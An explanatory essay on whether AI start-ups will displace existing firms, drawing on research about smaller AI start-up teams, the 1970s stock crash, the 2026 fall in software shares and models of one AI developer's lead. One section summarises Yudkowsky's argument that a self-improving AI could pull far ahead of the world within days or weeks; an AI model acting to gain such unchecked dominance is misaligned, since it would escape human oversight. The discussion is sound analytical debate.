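These figures compare start-ups in the same industry and age group. Without that adjustment, AI start-ups at Y Combinator averaged about 13 workers and the others 42, a gap of nearly 70 percent. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from differences in industry and age.

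Smaller workforces explain only a small part of the AI start-ups' 76 percent higher value per employee. If they had 12 percent fewer workers and the same total value, their value per employee would be only 14 percent higher, so investors must also have valued the companies themselves much more highly. That could reflect better businesses or enthusiasm for anything connected with AI.

Kim and Koning find that the difference in size comes from building AI into the product. Start-ups that did so had roughly ten fewer workers than similar firms. AI start-ups also named AI coding tools 2.6 times as often in their job advertisements, but naming these tools didn't predict a smaller workforce once the researchers accounted for other differences. The difference in size was greatest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI start-ups had about 30 percent as many workers as their peers. For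 example, a tutoring company that sells an AI tutor needs few human tutors, while one that gives its tutors a chatbot still needs nearly all of them.

This suggests that an existing firm won't bring its costs down to an entrant's level by adding AI tools to current jobs. The evidence is indirect because Kim and Koning compare start-ups with other start-ups. They also caution that their results are correlations. Small teams may also be easier to run when a company has few customers to support.

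If startups can operate with smaller teams, more of them could enter the market. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research in which venture investors focused on the industries most affected by AI made about 8 percent more investments, with first funding rounds about 12 percent smaller. These figures suggest that investors spread slightly less money across more companies, so an existing firm would face more rivals, each with less cash.

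### The stock market and the computer revolution

Investors may see the danger to existing firms many years before the entrants arrive. US share prices collapsed in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low for a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors realised computers would make existing companies' equipment and methods obsolete. The companies that would profit didn't yet exist or weren't on the stock market, so share prices fell and recovered only when the new firms listed.

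*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of US listed companies fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974, then rose to 132 percent by 1996. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996. Microsoft, for example, did not list until 1986.

Jovanovic rejects the usual explanation for the crash, the sharp rise in oil prices in 1973. He argues that oil was too small a part of costs to explain such a fall, and that shares in industries using a lot of oil fell no more than others. The worst losses were in industries that would later depend most on computers. But the argument requires investors in 1973 to have foreseen a technology that barely existed. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and a basic personal computer went on sale within two years, but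 probably few investors drew such large conclusions from them. High inflation and slower productivity growth also hurt shares in those years.

The later history of the old firms is encouraging for today's. Small companies' shares did nearly four times as well as large companies' between 1974 and 1982, which Jovanovic attributes to large firms resisting the new technology. During a wave of takeovers in the 1980s, many large firms changed, either under new owners or under the threat of a takeover. By 1990 large companies had regained all the ground they had lost to small ones since 1968, although some of the large companies were new by then.

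Replacement was also slow. Jovanovic calculates that companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2 percent of their share of the stock market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4 percent a year after 1974. Their share would halve in 31 years at the first rate and in 20 at the second. The computer revolution made old firms decline about 50 percent faster. An AI-driven surge would have to be far more disruptive than computers were to remove most existing firms within five years.

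### The fall in software shares in 2026

The sharpest recent test of existing firms came in software. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released additions to its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, for legal, financial and marketing work. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15 percent (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026). A large fund of software shares had lost 14 percent in six trading days, after falling 15 percent in January (Axios, *The AI disruption in software is here*, 2026). The wider software and services sector lost about $830 billion in market value over six sessions (Reuters, *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*, 2026).

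Software stocks then recovered for a time. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26 percent from late January to its low in April, but was up 5 percent for the year by 6 October. Over the same months, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. By late November, the software index was slightly down for the year again, according to a *Financial Times* report published in Arabic by Al Bayan.

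| Company | Share price, 2026 to late November |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +89% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +72% |
| Salesforce (customer records) | down more than 30% |
| Adobe (design software) | down more than 30% |
| Intuit (tax and accounting software) | −58% |

In February investors sold shares across almost the whole sector, but by November they were separating likely winners from likely losers. They favoured companies with large customer bases and their own data, as one would expect from Teece's argument, and companies that sold protection against AI-assisted hacking.

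A fall in a share price is a forecast, because a share is worth what investors expect to receive from the company in future. Suppose a firm earns $10 per share every year and investors want a return of 8 percent. If they expect the profit to last forever, the share is worth $10 ÷ 0.08 = $125. If they now expect it to last only ten more years, the share is worth $67. The price falls by 46 percent even though the firm's current sales, staff and profit have not changed.

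Investors who thought there was a 56 percent chance of that outcome would cut the price by 26 percent, the same as the software index's fall, so the fall was compatible with a large chance that nothing would go wrong. Other beliefs, such as an expectation of slower growth or higher interest rates, would also produce it. The recovery doesn't prove that the February forecast was wrong, since good profits in 2026 are weak evidence about profits in 2036. Brian Mulberry, a strategist whom Jose quotes, expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

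### Who would keep the profit

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, set out research questions for a world where any firm can hire what Dario Amodei called a "datacenter full of geniuses". Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, though it was not OpenAI's work. The three economists don't predict whether existing firms or start-ups would win. Start-ups have no old workflows to change, but large firms may find it easier to get computing power and good terms from AI developers.

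Speed of adjustment is central to the analysis by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs. If every firm can buy the same intelligence, those that can adjust more cheaply than their rivals earn extra profit until the others catch up. They suggest modelling a firm as a network of steps that turns inputs into products. A firm with a long chain of steps is harder to change because each step depends on the one before. The easiest gains are at the end of the chain, where no later step can hold them back. A publisher, for example, could automate its advertising copy without changing anything else, while automating its editing would affect design, printing and sales.

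They also ask what would happen to management. Companies have layers of staff partly so that scarce experts see only the problems nobody below them could solve. If AI can supply expert judgement to everyone, those layers lose part of their purpose, which fits the flatter start-ups in Kim and Koning's data. A large firm would then have to remove layers that its managers' careers depend on.

It is also unclear whether firms could keep any advantage. If AI can work out a competitor's methods from its products, trade secrets won't last long. A single founder with a staff of AI agents might build a valuable company, but other founders could copy it at almost no cost. More ideas would then lower prices for customers without necessarily raising firms' profits.

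Profit margins could also shrink because costs rise and prices fall. Suppose a firm charges $100, pays $20 for AI and $60 for everything else, and keeps $20. If a few AI developers control the supply and raise their price by half, the firm's profit falls to $10. If customers then use AI to find better offers and push the firm's price down by 10 percent, the profit is gone. This could happen even to a firm that had reorganised perfectly, so adapting in time may be necessary for survival but not enough.

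### One developer outgrowing everyone else

In the extreme case, existing firms compete with an AI developer that improves faster than the rest of the economy put together. Robin Hanson debated this possibility in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. They agreed that AI could bring enormous growth but disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or spread across the economy.

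Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within days or weeks. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes on average slightly less than one more, but grows very quickly if it causes slightly more than one. He also noted that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet give people abilities that chimpanzees can't approach. On this view, a small lead in the right design could be enough to pull far ahead, and the leader would have little need to trade with others.

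Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in different places. A company that leads in one area still buys most of its tools, materials and knowledge from others, and its discoveries leak out through staff, products and imitation. The industrial revolution made Britain rich first, but no single factory or city outgrew the world. To outgrow the world, one project would have to become better at nearly everything than all its suppliers and rivals together.

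Developments since then support parts of each argument. AI has advanced by drawing huge amounts of data, chips and money from the wider economy, and several developers have kept pace with one another, as Hanson would expect. But general methods work across many tasks, and AI now does part of the research inside AI companies, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli, tried to use data to determine whether that feedback can sustain itself.

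Scale is a separate obstacle. A developer that produced $50 billion of output a year and doubled it annually would need a little over nine years to match today's US economy of about $30 trillion.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, gives conditions under which an early lead lasts. The model compares a leader and a follower, which are groups of countries, so applying it to companies is an analogy. It follows the gaps between them in the quality of AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Copying erodes the lead in quality, while the lead in use shrinks as the leader runs out of new uses. But wider use also generates experience that improves the AI, and better AI brings wider use. Without an intelligence explosion or a shortage of hardware, the lead grows if:

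learning from use × extra use from better AI > erosion of the quality lead × erosion of the lead in use

Suppose the leader is 20 percent ahead in both quality and use, and each lead would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both feedback effects are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, and after 20 years the leader is nearly four times as far along as the follower. If both are 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01, and the lead shrinks to 2.5 percent over the same period. A moderate difference in how fast knowledge leaks can therefore determine whether a lead becomes permanent.

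Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between leader and follower eventually closed in only about 20 percent of runs. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment responded. Of these extreme runs, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. In most of the other 4 percent, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and pull further ahead.

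These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for the input that represents self-improving technology. That range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes the gap widen. Five eighths of the range is positive, so the choice of range alone makes most runs diverge. Among the diverging runs that stayed below the 100-fold mark, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

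The model also assumes that AI can replace people in all work and that each economy produces a single good, so slow sectors can't limit the leader. In practice, a developer with unmatched software would still need hospitals, building sites and power lines, and would often find it easier to sell AI to the firms that run them than to replace those firms.

The price existing firms pay for AI would depend on whether other developers could match the leading one. Suppose AI saves an insurer $30 on each claim and costs $2 to run. If several developers compete, the insurer pays close to $2 per claim and shares the rest of the saving with its policyholders. If only one developer can supply AI of that quality, it can charge nearly $30. The insurer then keeps its licence, customers and staff, but most of the gain goes to the developer.
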